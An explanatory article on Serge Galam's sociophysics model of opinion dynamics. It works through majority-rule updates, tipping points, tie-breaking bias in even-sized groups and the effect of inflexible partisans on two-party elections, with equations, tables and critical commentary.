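# The Galam model of opinion dynamics: stubborn partisans, contrarians and two-party elections

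## How the basic model works and where it came from

The Galam model describes mathematically how support for two rival choices, such as two candidates or Yes and No in a referendum, changes as people argue about them. Serge Galam, a French physicist now at Sciences Po in Paris, developed it from the 1980s onwards. It belongs to sociophysics, the use of statistical physics (the physics of how large numbers of atoms behave together) to model social and political behaviour.

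In the model, each member of a large population, called an agent, holds either opinion A or opinion B. The agents split into small groups, discuss, and adopt the opinion that most of their group held at the start. They then mix and form new groups. Agents who always follow their group's majority are called floaters, or conformists in Galam's recent papers. Fuller versions of the model add inflexibles, who never change their minds, and contrarians, who leave the group and then take the side opposite to its majority. Small shares of either can change who wins, but the reason is hard to see without the floaters-only version.

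### One update

Let p stand for support, the share of the population that holds A. The share for B is then 1 − p. An update is one round of discussion, and Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, sets it out for groups of three in steps that come down to these:

1. Sort all agents at random into groups of three.
2. Let each group vote, and give all three members the opinion of the majority.
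3. Mix all agents again, so that the next groups are new random draws. This is reshuffling.

A group of three can have eight different make-ups. Because the sorting is random, the chance of each depends only on p. The third column gives these chances for a population in which 45% hold A.

| Group | Chance | Chance at p = 0.45 | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | p³ | 0.091 | all A |
| AAB | p²(1 − p) | 0.111 | all A |
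| ABA | p²(1 − p) | 0.111 | all A |
| BAA | p²(1 − p) | 0.111 | all A |
| ABB | p(1 − p)² | 0.136 | all B |
| BAB | p(1 − p)² | 0.136 | all B |
| BBA | p(1 − p)² | 0.136 | all B |
| BBB | (1 − p)³ | 0.166 | all B |

A wins the first four groups. Adding their chances gives the new support, p':

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.45 the sum is 0.425, so A loses about two and a half points in one round. Suppose 3,000 agents, 1,350 of them for A, are split into 1,000 groups. In about 334 groups, two As outnumber a B, who switches to A. In about 408 groups, two Bs outnumber an A, who switches to B. The unanimous groups don't change. A therefore gains 334 supporters, loses 408, and ends with about 1,276. A shrinks because its supporters are outnumbered in more groups, not because B's supporters argue better.

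The same bookkeeping works for any p. In one update A gains a share p²(1 − p) of the population and loses a share p(1 − p)², and the difference is

p' − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below one half and positive whenever it is above.

Without reshuffling, the process stops. Every group is unanimous right after a vote, so if the same three people met again, no one would change opinion and support would stay at 0.425. Reshuffling puts holders of A and B back in the same groups. It also makes the equation exact for a very large population, because the opinions of the members of each new group are independent. Galam (2026), in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, uses this to reject the common description of his equation as an approximation, and within the model he is right. Whether real people mix this thoroughly is a separate question for a later section. He also derives the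 same equation by following a single agent. An agent who holds A switches only if both companions hold B, and an agent who holds B switches only if both companions hold A, so the chance of holding A afterwards is p[p² + 2p(1 − p)] + (1 − p)p², which multiplies out to the formula above.

To follow a whole debate one feeds each result back into the equation. Starting from 0.45, support for A runs

0.45 → 0.43 → 0.39 → 0.34 → 0.26 → 0.17 → 0.08 → 0.02 → 0.00

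Galam uses this series as his standard example in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*. The final figure is rounded; about nine agents in ten thousand still hold A after eight updates. The decline starts slowly, is steepest in the middle, and slows again once so few agents hold A that most groups contain none of them.

### Fixed points and slopes

A fixed point is a level of support that an update leaves unchanged. Setting p' = p gives p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. At 0 and 1, everyone already agrees. At 1/2, the two camps are the same size, so the conversions in each direction cancel.

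Support that is slightly off one of these points may move towards it or away from it. From 0.02, the next update brings support closer to 0, whereas from 0.45 each update takes it further from 1/2. A fixed point that support moves towards is called an attractor. One that it moves away from is a tipping point, because it divides the starting levels of support that lead to a win from those that lead to a loss (Galam's older papers call it a separator).

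There is a general test, and every later version of the model relies on it. Near a fixed point, the distance after an update is roughly the distance before it multiplied by the slope of the equation at that point, that is, by how much p' changes when p changes a little. If the slope lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks with each round and the point is an attractor. If the slope is above 1, the distance grows and the point is a tipping point. (A slope below −1 also pushes support away, while throwing it from one side to the other each time, but this takes a very large share of contrarians.)

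For groups of three, the slope is 6p(1 − p). It equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so both are strong attractors. At p = 1/2 it equals 1.5, so one half is a tipping point, and a small lead or deficit grows by about half with each update. By this rule, a 5-point deficit becomes 7.5 points after one update and 11.25 after two, while the full equation gives 7.5 and 11.1. The rule overestimates larger deficits by more, because support cannot fall below zero.

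The slope also gives an estimate of how long a debate lasts. For the gap to grow tenfold, from 0.05 to the full 0.5, takes 5.7 rounds at a factor of 1.5 per round. Galam adds a fitted correction of 1.85 for the slower last stretch, which gives 7.5, or 8 after rounding, as in the series. The same calculation from 0.30 gives 4, which is also correct. A start much closer to the tipping point takes longer. From 0.49, support takes four rounds to fall to 0.45 and twelve in all to reach 0.00.

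### Larger groups

The same method works for any odd group size r, such as 5 or 9. We add up the probabilities of all the group compositions in which A has a majority. The fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1, but the slope at 1/2 increases with r.

One member's opinion decides a group's vote only when the other members split evenly. Any of the r members could be the one who decides, so the slope at 1/2 is r times the chance of an even split. In a group of three, the other two disagree half the time, so the slope is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In a group of nine, the other eight split four against four only 27.3% of the time, but the slope is higher, at 9 × 0.273 = 2.46. The slope keeps increasing with group size because the chance of an even split falls more slowly than the number of members rises.

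| Group size r | Chance that the others split evenly | Slope at 1/2 | Support after one update from 0.45 | Updates until support rounds to 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.46 | 0.38 | 4 |

Sampling explains the pattern just as well. Three people drawn at random from a population that leans 55 to 45 towards B will often contain an A majority. Nine people will do so less often, and a thousand almost never. A larger group is more likely to have the same majority as the whole population, so a larger share of its members, on average, end up on the side that was already ahead. If the entire population meets as one group, a single update brings everyone to the majority opinion.

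Even-sized groups are another story, because they can tie, and the rule for settling ties can move the tipping point far from one half.

### From strikes to elections to public debate

The equation is older than its use for opinions, but Galam's first model of collective behaviour did not contain it. In *Sociophysics*, Galam, Gefen and Shapir (1982) modelled a strike in a large plant much as physicists model a magnet. Each worker's behaviour is a number between −1 (on strike) and +1 (working at full effort). Differences between workers' behaviour and low wages both cause dissatisfaction, and the plant settles into the state where total dissatisfaction is lowest. When workers influence one another strongly, the plant has two possible states, work and strike, and near the transition between them a small group calling for a strike can lead everyone to strike. They also found that ending a strike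 costs more in wages than preventing it.

The three physicists listed the objections they expected: people are far more complicated than atoms, they differ from one another, and a society has too many relevant factors. They replied that physicists already describe enormously complicated systems with a handful of quantities, and that quite different materials behave alike close to an abrupt change of state. This shows that drastic simplification can succeed, but not that it succeeds for people. They wrote only of a "hope" that social groups would fall into the known physical classes.

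According to Galam, in *Sociophysics*, a personal testimony from 2004, the chairman of the physics department at Tel Aviv University locked the typed manuscript away to protect the department's reputation, and the paper went out only after a tenured professor, Alexander Voronel, took responsibility for it. Galam claims that this paper founded sociophysics, but acknowledges earlier work in the same spirit by Wolfgang Weidlich in 1971 and by Earl Callen and Don Shapiro in 1974.

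The equation for groups of three comes from a 1986 model of voting. Physicists who study phase transitions often replace a block of neighbouring atoms with one imaginary atom that points the way most of the block points, then repeat the step on the coarser system. Galam treated each replacement as an election. *Application of Statistical Physics to Politics* (Galam, 1999) describes a version in which random groups of three people each elect a representative by majority, the representatives form groups of three and elect the next level, and so on up to a president. If a share p of one level holds A, the chance that a representative on the next level holds A is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A party with 43% at the bottom has 40% one level up, then 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%, and none on the seventh level.

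Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, a review of his own work, insists that the voting hierarchy and the public debate are different models even though they share an equation. In the hierarchy nobody changes opinion. Each election adds new people above the old ones, and six levels of election need 729 voters at the bottom. In a debate the same people stay where they are and change their minds. At the top of a hierarchy, p is one candidate's chance of becoming president, whereas in a debate it is the share of the population that holds one opinion. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, point to a forerunner of the hierarchy in a 1952 paper by Alfonso Shimbel, who compared a communication network to a pyramid of elections.

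Agents first converted one another in 1998, in *Competing Species Dynamics*, by Galam, Chopard and colleagues. In this model, members of two species wander over a square grid and fight when four of them meet at a site. The majority converts the rest to its own kind, and one species has the advantage in a tie. The paper also gave two examples from outside biology, smokers against non-smokers and PC against Macintosh. When fights were rare and individuals wandered a long way between them, the outcome matched the older voting theory, because long wandering had the same effect as imposed reshuffling.

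Four years later, in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, Galam replaced the species with opinions. He wanted to explain why reforms that begin with broad support often fail once the public starts to discuss them. His examples were the French government's failed reforms of 2000 and the Irish No to the Treaty of Nice. People in the model meet in groups of varying sizes in offices, houses, bars and restaurants, and each person's argument counts the same. If every group had an odd number of people, the initial majority would always win, so the explanation has to come from ties in even groups. In 2003 Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner published an almost identical model restricted to odd groups. Starnini and colleagues regard it as an independent invention; Galam, writing the same year, described it as a further exploration of his own model, restricted to groups of three.

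### How long is an update?

Applying the equation to an election requires a starting value, which is meant to come from polls, and a number of updates. Newspapers, advertising and private information act on people one at a time, and Galam includes their whole effect in the initial support. All later changes in support come from conversation. In *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (2020), he states strictly that all external influence is cut off at the start of the dynamics.

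The equation magnifies polling errors as well as real leads, so the forecast is sensitive to the poll in a close race. Five updates turn 49% support into 42% and 51% into 58%, so a two-point polling error near 50% can make the model predict the wrong winner by a wide margin.

The number of updates is harder to determine. In the 2002 paper Galam assumed about one discussion a day, and in his examples a reform that began with 70% support lost all of it within seven to sixteen days. National elections don't produce such unanimous results. A year later he wrote that an update may correspond to "some number of days" and that complete polarisation would take much longer than a campaign, so election day interrupts the process. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* contains the same argument. A party that starts with 45% support loses by 39% to 61% if the vote comes after two updates, and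 by 34% to 66% if it comes after three.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. At one discussion a day, eight updates take eight days, but if a start at 0.45 is still unfinished after a two-month campaign, each update must last more than a week. Neither paper measures how long an update lasts, so it can be chosen freely. With groups of three, the same opening poll can lead to an ordinary defeat or a rout, depending on how many updates fit into the campaign. With only floaters and odd-sized groups, whoever leads at the start stays ahead throughout, so the model's prediction of the winner does not depend on this choice and is much firmer than its prediction of the score.

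If a major event such as a scandal, war or televised debate moves many voters at once, Galam takes a new poll and restarts the equation from there. Suppose A has slid from 45% to 39% when a scandal hits the B candidate and lifts A to 52%. The earlier slide then has no further effect, and the next three updates take A to 53%, 54% and 57%. The equation cannot predict the scandal, and the procedure does not specify in advance how large an event must be to justify a restart. A forecaster who decides that only after the votes are in can explain away almost any wrong forecast, so for a fair test the starting poll and any restart must be recorded before election day.

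## Ties in even-sized groups and how a minority can win

Galam's explanation of how reforms lose broad support during discussion depends on even-sized groups, with four as the standard case. If two members hold A and two hold B, there is no majority to follow. When the population is evenly divided, 37.5% of groups of four tie in this way, as do half of groups of two.

Galam assumes that the members of a tied group fall into doubt and then all settle on the side that fits a prejudice they share. A group tied over a reform ends up against it, because people in doubt tend to keep what they know, while a group tied over a new high-tech product ends up wanting it. *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* calls these effects the "Tip to the Status Quo" and the "Tip to the Novelty". "Prejudice" here ranges from plain caution to religious belief, sexism and racism. The model represents any such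 prejudice by a single number, the tie-breaking bias k, which is the probability that a tied group settles on A. If k = 1, A wins every tie, and if k = 0, B does. Values in between describe a population in which people lean different ways when in doubt.

### One update in groups of four

The calculation is the same as for groups of three, with one extra kind of group. The third column shows a population in which only 30% hold A.

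| Group | Chance | Chance at p = 0.30 | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A | p⁴ | 0.008 | all A |
| 3 A, 1 B | 4p³(1 − p) | 0.076 | all A |
| 2 A, 2 B | 6p²(1 − p)² | 0.265 | all A with probability k, otherwise all B |
| 1 A, 3 B | 4p(1 − p)³ | 0.412 | all B |
| 4 B | (1 − p)⁴ | 0.240 | all B |

The 4 counts the ways to place one dissenter among four people, and the 6 counts the ways to place two. Adding up the groups that A wins gives

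p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6k p²(1 − p)²

Suppose 4,000 agents, 1,200 of them for A, form 1,000 groups, and k = 1. In about 265 tied groups, two holders of B switch to A, which makes 529 converts. In another 76 groups, three As convert a single B. Against that, three Bs convert a lone A in 412 groups. A gains 605 supporters, loses 412, and ends the round with 1,393. It is still outnumbered by more than a thousand, and it has grown. Further rounds give

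0.30 → 0.35 → 0.43 → 0.58 → 0.80 → 0.97 → 1.00

If B had won the ties instead, the same 1,200 supporters would have shrunk to about 335 in one round.

### Where the tipping point goes

Subtracting p from both sides of the equation gives

p' − p = p(1 − p)[3(1 − 2k)p² − (1 − 6k)p − 1]

The fixed points are therefore 0, 1 and any level of support at which the bracket is zero. The slope at 0 and at 1 is zero, so both are attractors, as before. The bracket is a quadratic, and only one of its solutions lies between 0 and 1. Galam (2016), in *The Trump Phenomenon An Explanation from Sociophysics*, gives it as

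tipping point = [1 − 6k + √(13 − 36k + 36k²)] / [6(1 − 2k)]

At k = 1/2 this formula gives 0/0, but the bracket reduces to 2p − 1, so the tipping point is p = 1/2.

| k | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support A needs at the start | 0.768 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.232 |

For any given k there is only one tipping point, although Galam often writes that prejudice splits the 50% tipping point into two. Its value depends on which side's share is measured. If A wins all ties, A needs 23.2% to prevail and B needs 76.8%.

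A small change in k moves the tipping point only slightly, but it can change which side wins. Galam (2005), in *Heterogeneous believes, segregation and extremism in the making of public opinions*, imagines a city where k = 0.51 and a suburb where k = 0.53. (The paper defines k as the chance that a tie goes against the proposal rather than for it, so its figures are 0.49 and 0.47.) The tipping points are 49.25% and 47.8%. If 51% favour a proposal in both places, both end up unanimously for it. If 49% do, the suburb adopts it and the city rejects it. Galam offers this as a reason why similar neighbourhoods can feel very differently about, for example, their safety. But at 49% the city starts only a quarter of a percentage point below its tipping point and needs about fifteen updates to become unanimous, so in a real town chance alone could push it the other way early on.

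The same paper shows that the average k alone does not determine the outcome. Suppose two classes of equal size each start with 25% support for a proposal, and one always resolves ties in its favour while the other always resolves them against it. If the classes never talk to each other, support goes to 100% in the first and 0% in the second, leaving the whole population at 50%. If they mix, their leanings roughly cancel, the population behaves much as if k were 1/2, and the initial 75% majority against the proposal wins in both classes.

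### Mixing group sizes

Real conversations involve pairs, threes and fours, and some people talk to nobody. Galam allowed for this in his 2002 paper by giving each person a chance of landing in a group of each size. Support after a round of discussion is the average of the results for each group size, weighted by those chances.

With equal chances for sizes 1 to 4 and every tie going to B, a person alone keeps A with chance p, a pair ends up for A with chance p², a three with chance 3p² − 2p³, and a four with chance 4p³ − 3p⁴. The average is

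p' = (p + 4p² + 2p³ − 3p⁴) / 4

and the tipping point is (√37 − 1)/6, or 0.847. An opinion that offends the shared prejudice needs nearly 85% support to survive a debate, and its rival needs only 15.3%. In the 2016 paper Galam starts such an opinion at 80%. It still has 75.6% after three updates and 65.5% after six, but only 51.4% after eight and 40.8% after nine.

Nine rounds of updating turn a huge majority into a minority. The majority loses barely one percentage point in the first round, well within the error of an ordinary poll, and more than ten in the last. Splitting the losses in these two rounds by group size shows where they come from.

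| Group size | Support after the first update, from 0.800 | Support after the ninth update, from 0.514 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.521 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.334 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.408 |

At the start, groups of four add supporters of A, because 80% is above their tipping point of 76.8%. A's losses come from the pairs. A pair supports A after an update only if both members already did, so pairs alone would square A's support at each update, and any majority short of unanimity would eventually lose. For any k, the change in support in a population of pairs is (2k − 1)p(1 − p), which has the same sign at every level of support. There is therefore no tipping point between 0 and 1, and the winner depends only on the prejudice.

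Galam's 2002 paper calculates the initial support a reform needs when a share w of people meet in pairs, the rest meet in threes, and all ties go against the reform. Support must exceed 1/[2(1 − w)]. This threshold is 56% with 10% of people in pairs, 71% with 30%, and 100% with half, so in that last case the reform fails whatever its initial support.

People who talk to nobody (groups of one) slow the process without moving the tipping point. In *Modeling Rumors*, Galam (2003) leaves them out and puts a third of the population in each of sizes 2, 3 and 4. The tipping point is still 0.847, but support of 80% falls to 41% in seven updates instead of nine. Adding groups of five, with equal shares in sizes 1 to 5, moves the tipping point to 0.278 for the favoured side and 0.722 for the other, because groups of five cannot tie, so they amplify whatever majority exists.

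These must be shares of people, although the 2016 paper describes them as shares of groups. The two differ because a group of four holds four times as many people as a group of one. If there were equally many groups of each size from 1 to 4, only a fifth of the population would be in pairs, and the tipping point would drop from 0.847 to 0.787. Galam chose the shares as illustrations and did not count actual gatherings. In his two main examples from 2002, both with realistic-looking mixtures of group sizes, the tipping points are 0.74 and 0.85, so a reform with 80% support would survive in the first and fail in the second.

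### If tied groups stay split, or toss a coin

Galam concedes that a physicist would probably leave a tied group as it is and reshuffle. Half the members of each tied group then still hold A, so ties contribute half of 6p²(1 − p)² to the new support, as in the equation with k = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin in each tied group has the same effect on the total, although far more individuals change their minds. Either way, the tipping point returns to one half and the initial majority wins.

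A group of four that breaks ties with a fair coin has the same chance of adopting each opinion as a group of three. The coin is equivalent to removing one member at random and letting the other three vote. A majority of four to nil or three to one survives the removal. In a two-two tie, the side that loses a member loses the vote, and each side is equally likely to lose one. Toth and Galam (2021), in *Deviations from the Majority*, give the general rule that an even group of size r with a fair tie-break follows the same equation as a group of r − 1. A pair therefore behaves like a person alone, which is why pairs with k = 1/2 leave support unchanged. Galam (2025), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, finds that groups of four and three also match when contrarians are present.

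So even-sized groups alone do not help a minority. The minority in Galam's model has no organisation or lobby, as Galam stresses, but the rule for ties still gives one side an advantage. *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics* (2019), a mathematical study of the version in which ties go to the negative opinion, describes this as a bias built into the system.

The bias can be partial. If half of the tied groups stay split and the other half go to the status quo, k is effectively 0.25, and a reform discussed in groups of four needs two-thirds support at the start to win. That threshold is still high, but more believable than 77%.

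Larger groups weaken the effect. The table shows the tipping point for a side that wins every tie, taken from Galam's *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion* (2008), and the chance of a tie in an evenly divided population.

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tie at p = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Tipping point at k = 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

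As groups grow, ties become rarer and majority rule amplifies a lead more strongly, as it does in odd-sized groups. In groups of twenty, winning all the ties instead of half of them adds about 8.8 points per update near one half, but each update also multiplies a deficit by about 3.5. A side that starts 3.5 points below one half would fall to 12.3 points below if ties were split evenly, and winning them all brings it back to 3.5. If it starts any lower, it loses. Galam argues that large gatherings break up into small conversations, so the small sizes are what matter. This is plausible for a dinner party, but less clearly so for an online thread.

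### Reading the prejudice off the issue

Galam first used the tie rule for hierarchies of elected committees. There it needs no psychological explanation, because an organisation can decide that a tied committee keeps the incumbents, or give its chair a second vote, and anyone can look up such a rule before the vote. Galam's 2008 review describes a simulation with 16,384 voters in groups of four, in which challengers failed to win the presidency with 76.07% of the bottom level but won it with 77.05%.

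Nobody can look up k for a public debate. Galam argues that people are unaware of most of their prejudices, that tied groups believe they choose at random, and that different issues bring out different prejudices in the same people, so he infers k from the subject of the debate. *Modeling Rumors* does this for the rumour, popular in France in 2002, that no plane had hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. Galam assumes that 20% of the population believes it at first, above the 15.3% it needs to take over, and that tied groups adopt it because the French are suspicious of the United States. He writes that the rumour died in England because the English are more sympathetic to the United States. He cites one book for the French attitude, no source for the English attitude and no poll for the 20%. In his equations the whole population ends up believing the rumour, which did not happen in France,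 and he credits newspaper editors with stopping it.

With equal shares of group sizes 1 to 4, a side that starts anywhere between 15.3% and 84.7% wins if k = 1 and loses if k = 0. Within that range, the prejudice that breaks ties determines the winner, and many issues can evoke more than one prejudice, since a reform can look like a risk to some and a novelty to others. The value of k can also change. The 2016 paper treats it as constant during a debate, on the grounds that prejudices take years or decades to form, yet its explanation of Trump's nomination has k jump from 0 to 1 after a shocking statement.

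Kułakowski and Nawojczyk (2008), in *The Galam Model of Minority Opinion Spreading and the Marriage Gap*, tested the tie rule on data that Galam had not chosen, treating a married couple as a permanent group of two. In a poll before the 2004 US presidential election, single men preferred John Kerry to George W. Bush by 65 to 32, and single women by 59 to 38. If married people started with the same preferences, couples formed without regard to politics, and every divided couple settled on Bush as the conservative choice, Kerry would get only the couples in which both partners preferred him, a share of 0.65 × 0.59, or 38%. Bush would get the 56% of couples with at least one Bush supporter. In the poll, married women preferred Bush by 56 to 40 and married men by 59 to 39.

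The fit is striking for a calculation whose only free choice is that doubt favours Bush. Kułakowski and Nawojczyk conclude only that the data do not exclude the mechanism. The starting assumption is weak because married people differ from single people in age, income and religion, and could have preferred Bush before discussing him with their spouses. Separating the two explanations would require asking both partners how they leaned before they talked, but the poll recorded only their preferences afterwards.

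## What the equations say about stubborn partisans

In the model described so far, an agent who loses a vote always gives way. But some people would never vote for the other candidate, whatever their partner or friends think. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, add these inflexibles to the equation. Inflexibles argue and vote like everyone else, but they never change their opinion. Those who hold A make up a share a of the population, those who hold B make up a share b, and the rest are floaters. The groups have three members, so ties cannot occur, and any defeat of the initial majority must come from the inflexibles.

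Galam and Jacobs wrote that this behaviour "has not been studied so far", and Jacobs repeated the sentence in his Leiden thesis, *Strategy dynamics* (2020). The claim was too strong, since Starnini and colleagues trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Galam and the psychologist Serge Moscovici, and to a 2003 model by Mauro Mobilia in which agents drift back to an opinion they favour.

### Counting the holdouts

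Inflexibles change the result of a discussion only in groups that split two to one, and only when the lone dissenter is an inflexible. A given inflexible for A ends up alone against two holders of B with chance (1 − p)². Across the population, a share a(1 − p)² therefore keeps opinion A where floaters would have dropped it. In the same way, a share bp² keeps opinion B. Correcting the floaters-only equation for both gives

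p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)² − bp²

Galam and Jacobs write the lead in inflexibles as x = a − b. Putting a = b + x into the equation and collecting powers of p gives their version:

p' = −2p³ + (3 + x)p² − 2(b + x)p + b + x

In the earlier example, 1,350 of the 3,000 agents hold A. If all of them are floaters, A gains 334 supporters in one update and loses 408. If 300 of the 1,350 are inflexibles (a = 0.10, b = 0), about 91 of the 408 agents who would have switched to B stay with A. A then loses only 317 supporters and still gains 334, so it grows by 17 even though B has the majority. If B also has 150 inflexibles, 30 of the 334 agents who would have switched to A stay with B, and A shrinks by about 13.

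Inflexibles help their side by staying with it when they would otherwise have switched, so they can vote for it again in the next group. They don't need better arguments, and they win no extra votes.

### Inflexibles on one side only

With b = 0, the change in one update factors neatly:

p' − p = (1 − p)[2p² − (1 + a)p + a]

Full support for A (p = 1) is always a fixed point. The bracket gives two more:

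p = [1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²)] / 4

The lower fixed point is an attractor and the higher one is a tipping point. When a = 0, they are at 0 and 1/2, as before, and they move towards each other as a rises.

| Inflexibles for A (a) | Where A settles if it loses | Support A needs at the start to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.472 |
| 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.435 |
| 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
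| 0.17 | 0.269 | 0.316 |
| 0.20 | none | none |

A side with inflexibles can no longer vanish, and when it loses it keeps more supporters than its inflexibles. If they make up 15% of the population (a = 0.15), the losing side settles at 20% support, because its inflexibles keep winning over a few floaters. As these floaters drift away, new converts replace them.

The two fixed points merge when the expression under the root reaches zero, at a = 3 − 2√2, or 17.2%. Both then sit at 29.3% support. Above that share the bracket is positive everywhere, support for A rises from any starting level, and the only resting place left is unanimity for A. (Contrarians have a threshold of their own that also rounds to 17%, but it is exactly one sixth and comes from a different mechanism.)

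Galam and Jacobs illustrate this with a = 0.20 and a start at 20%, so that at first A has no supporters except its inflexibles:

0.20 → 0.23 → 0.25 → 0.27 → 0.29 → 0.30 → 0.32 → 0.33 → 0.35 → 0.36 → 0.38 → 0.40 → 0.42 → 0.45 → 0.49 → 0.53

Support passes one half only at the fifteenth update. Six more take it to 1.00.

The 17% figure applies to groups of three. For groups of four that break ties with a fair coin, the same calculation gives 15%. Floaters alone behave identically in groups of three and four, as the previous section showed. But when the population is evenly divided, an inflexible is on the losing side more often in a group of four (5 times in 16) than in a group of three (1 in 4), so it holds out against the group more often.

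### Equal shares on both sides

One-sided stubbornness is rare in politics, since a cause that attracts fanatics usually creates some on the other side. If a = b, the change in one update becomes

p' − p = (1 − 2p)(p² − p + b)

One half is a fixed point again, whatever the value of b. The others are

p = [1 ± √(1 − 4b)] / 2

which exist only while b is below 1/4. The slope at one half is 1.5 − 2b, so each additional inflexible weakens the pull away from the centre.

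| Inflexibles on each side | Final support of the winner | Final support of the loser | Slope at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 1.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.887 | 0.113 | 1.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.724 | 0.276 | 1.10 |
| 0.24 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.90 |

When the inflexible share on each side, b, is below 25% of the population, the initial majority wins, by a margin that shrinks as b grows. From 25% upwards, 50% support changes from a tipping point into the only attractor, and every debate ends in a tie. This requires at least half the population to be inflexible, which is a large share.

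The change at 25% is sharp only if the debate continues indefinitely. If A starts at 55%, its lead should grow with 24% inflexibles on each side and vanish with 26%. But after ten updates, A has 55.8% in the first population and 53.9% in the second. Over the length of a campaign, the two populations are hard to tell apart, and in both the opening poll is a decent forecast.

Galam (2023), in *Unanimity, Coexistence, and Rigidity*, puts the threshold for groups of four at 2/9 (22%). The same method gives 7/24 (29%) for groups of five, which amplify a majority more strongly, so more inflexibles are needed to counter it. Galam also calculates that in groups of four with 25% inflexibles on each side, 15.6% of the population switches sides in each update once the population has settled at fifty-fifty. Galam calls this state "frozen" and sees it as a basis for hatred between the two camps.

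In an evenly split population, a floater in a group of three has a 1/4 chance of meeting two opponents and switching at each update, however many inflexibles there are. When there are many inflexibles, few people switch because few are floaters. The equation has no term for feelings, so the step from little switching to hatred is Galam's own interpretation.

### A small lead in inflexibles

Equal shares are a special case, and the result is fragile. Write d for A's distance from one half, so that p = 1/2 + d. The equation becomes

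d' = x/4 + (3/2 − a − b)d + xd² − 2d³

When opinion is split fifty-fifty, one inflexible in four faces two opponents and holds out, so a lead of x in inflexibles gives A an extra x/4 in every update. Because of this term, one half is no longer a fixed point unless x is zero. The same happens in the quite different model of *Extending the Biswas--Chatterjee--Sen model with nonconformists and inflexibles* (2026), which has three opinion levels. There, any imbalance in inflexibles, however small, removes the balanced state.

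For a small lead, the terms in d² and d³ hardly matter. Setting d' = d then gives

d ≈ x/(4(a + b) − 2) ≈ x/(8b − 2)

The sign depends on whether b is above or below 1/4, and so does the meaning of the result.

**When b is below 1/4**, d is negative and locates the tipping point, which moves down and so favours A. Galam and Jacobs take b = 0.15 and x = 0.02, that is, 17% inflexibles for A against 15% for B. The formula puts the tipping point at 47.5%, and the full equation at 47.2%. The two attractors are 22% and 82%. From 48%, A wins:

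0.480 → 0.481 → 0.483 → 0.485 → 0.487 → 0.490 → 0.493 → 0.497 → 0.502

A loses if it starts at 46%. A larger lead pushes the tipping point down until it meets the lower attractor and both disappear, as in the one-sided case. With b = 0.15, this happens at a lead of about 5.5 points, and beyond that A wins from any start. Galam and Jacobs give a formula for this critical lead at every value of b. The table converts the critical lead into the total A needs.

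| Inflexibles for B | Lead that makes A certain to win | Inflexibles A then has |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.2 points | 17.2% |
| 5% | 13.1 points | 18.1% |
| 10% | 9.2 points | 19.2% |
| 15% | 5.5 points | 20.5% |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 22.2% |
| 25% | any lead | just over 25% |

As B gains inflexibles, the lead A needs shrinks quickly, but the total A needs stays between 17% and 25% of the population, provided B has fewer. Galam and Jacobs conclude that a camp should aim above all for a lead in inflexibles, "even small". That is good advice when the other side already has 20%. Against an opponent with 5%, each point of a small lead lowers the tipping point by less than a point, and ordinary persuasion before the debate begins would do as much.

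When b is above 1/4, d is positive and gives the point where support settles. At b = 0.30 the divisor is 0.4, so each percentage point by which A's inflexibles outnumber B's moves A's final share 2.5 points above 50%. A country with 31% inflexibles for A and 30% for B should end up near 52.5 to 47.5, even if A began with 35%.

The rule is an approximation that holds only for very small leads. The full equation gives 52.3% for a lead of one point, 54.1% for two and 57.9% for five. The gain per point shrinks because the extra inflexibles also raise a + b and the cubic term limits support. Closer to the threshold, the approximation fails at smaller leads. At b = 0.26 it gives a gain of 12.5 points for each point of lead, but in the full equation a one-point lead adds only 6.6. At b = 0.40 the effect falls to about 0.8 points per point of lead, since few floaters remain for either side to win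 over.

Unlike in the elections of the earlier sections, the final result here depends only on the shares of inflexibles, not on opening support. Forecasts are therefore vulnerable to errors in measuring those shares rather than errors in the opening poll, and the equation magnifies them. If a survey puts inflexibles at 30% for each camp but is off by one point for one of them, the forecast can be a tie when the true shares would give a clear winner.

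### The slow stretch, and elections that come too early

In the series that starts from 20% with a = 0.20, support rises slowly through the thirties. There is no longer a tipping point, but growth is still slow near the level of support where it disappeared. The bracket in the one-sided equation reaches its lowest value, 0.02, near 30%. Multiplied by 1 − p, that gives a gain of 1.4 points per update. With about 17.2% inflexibles, the gain there would be zero.

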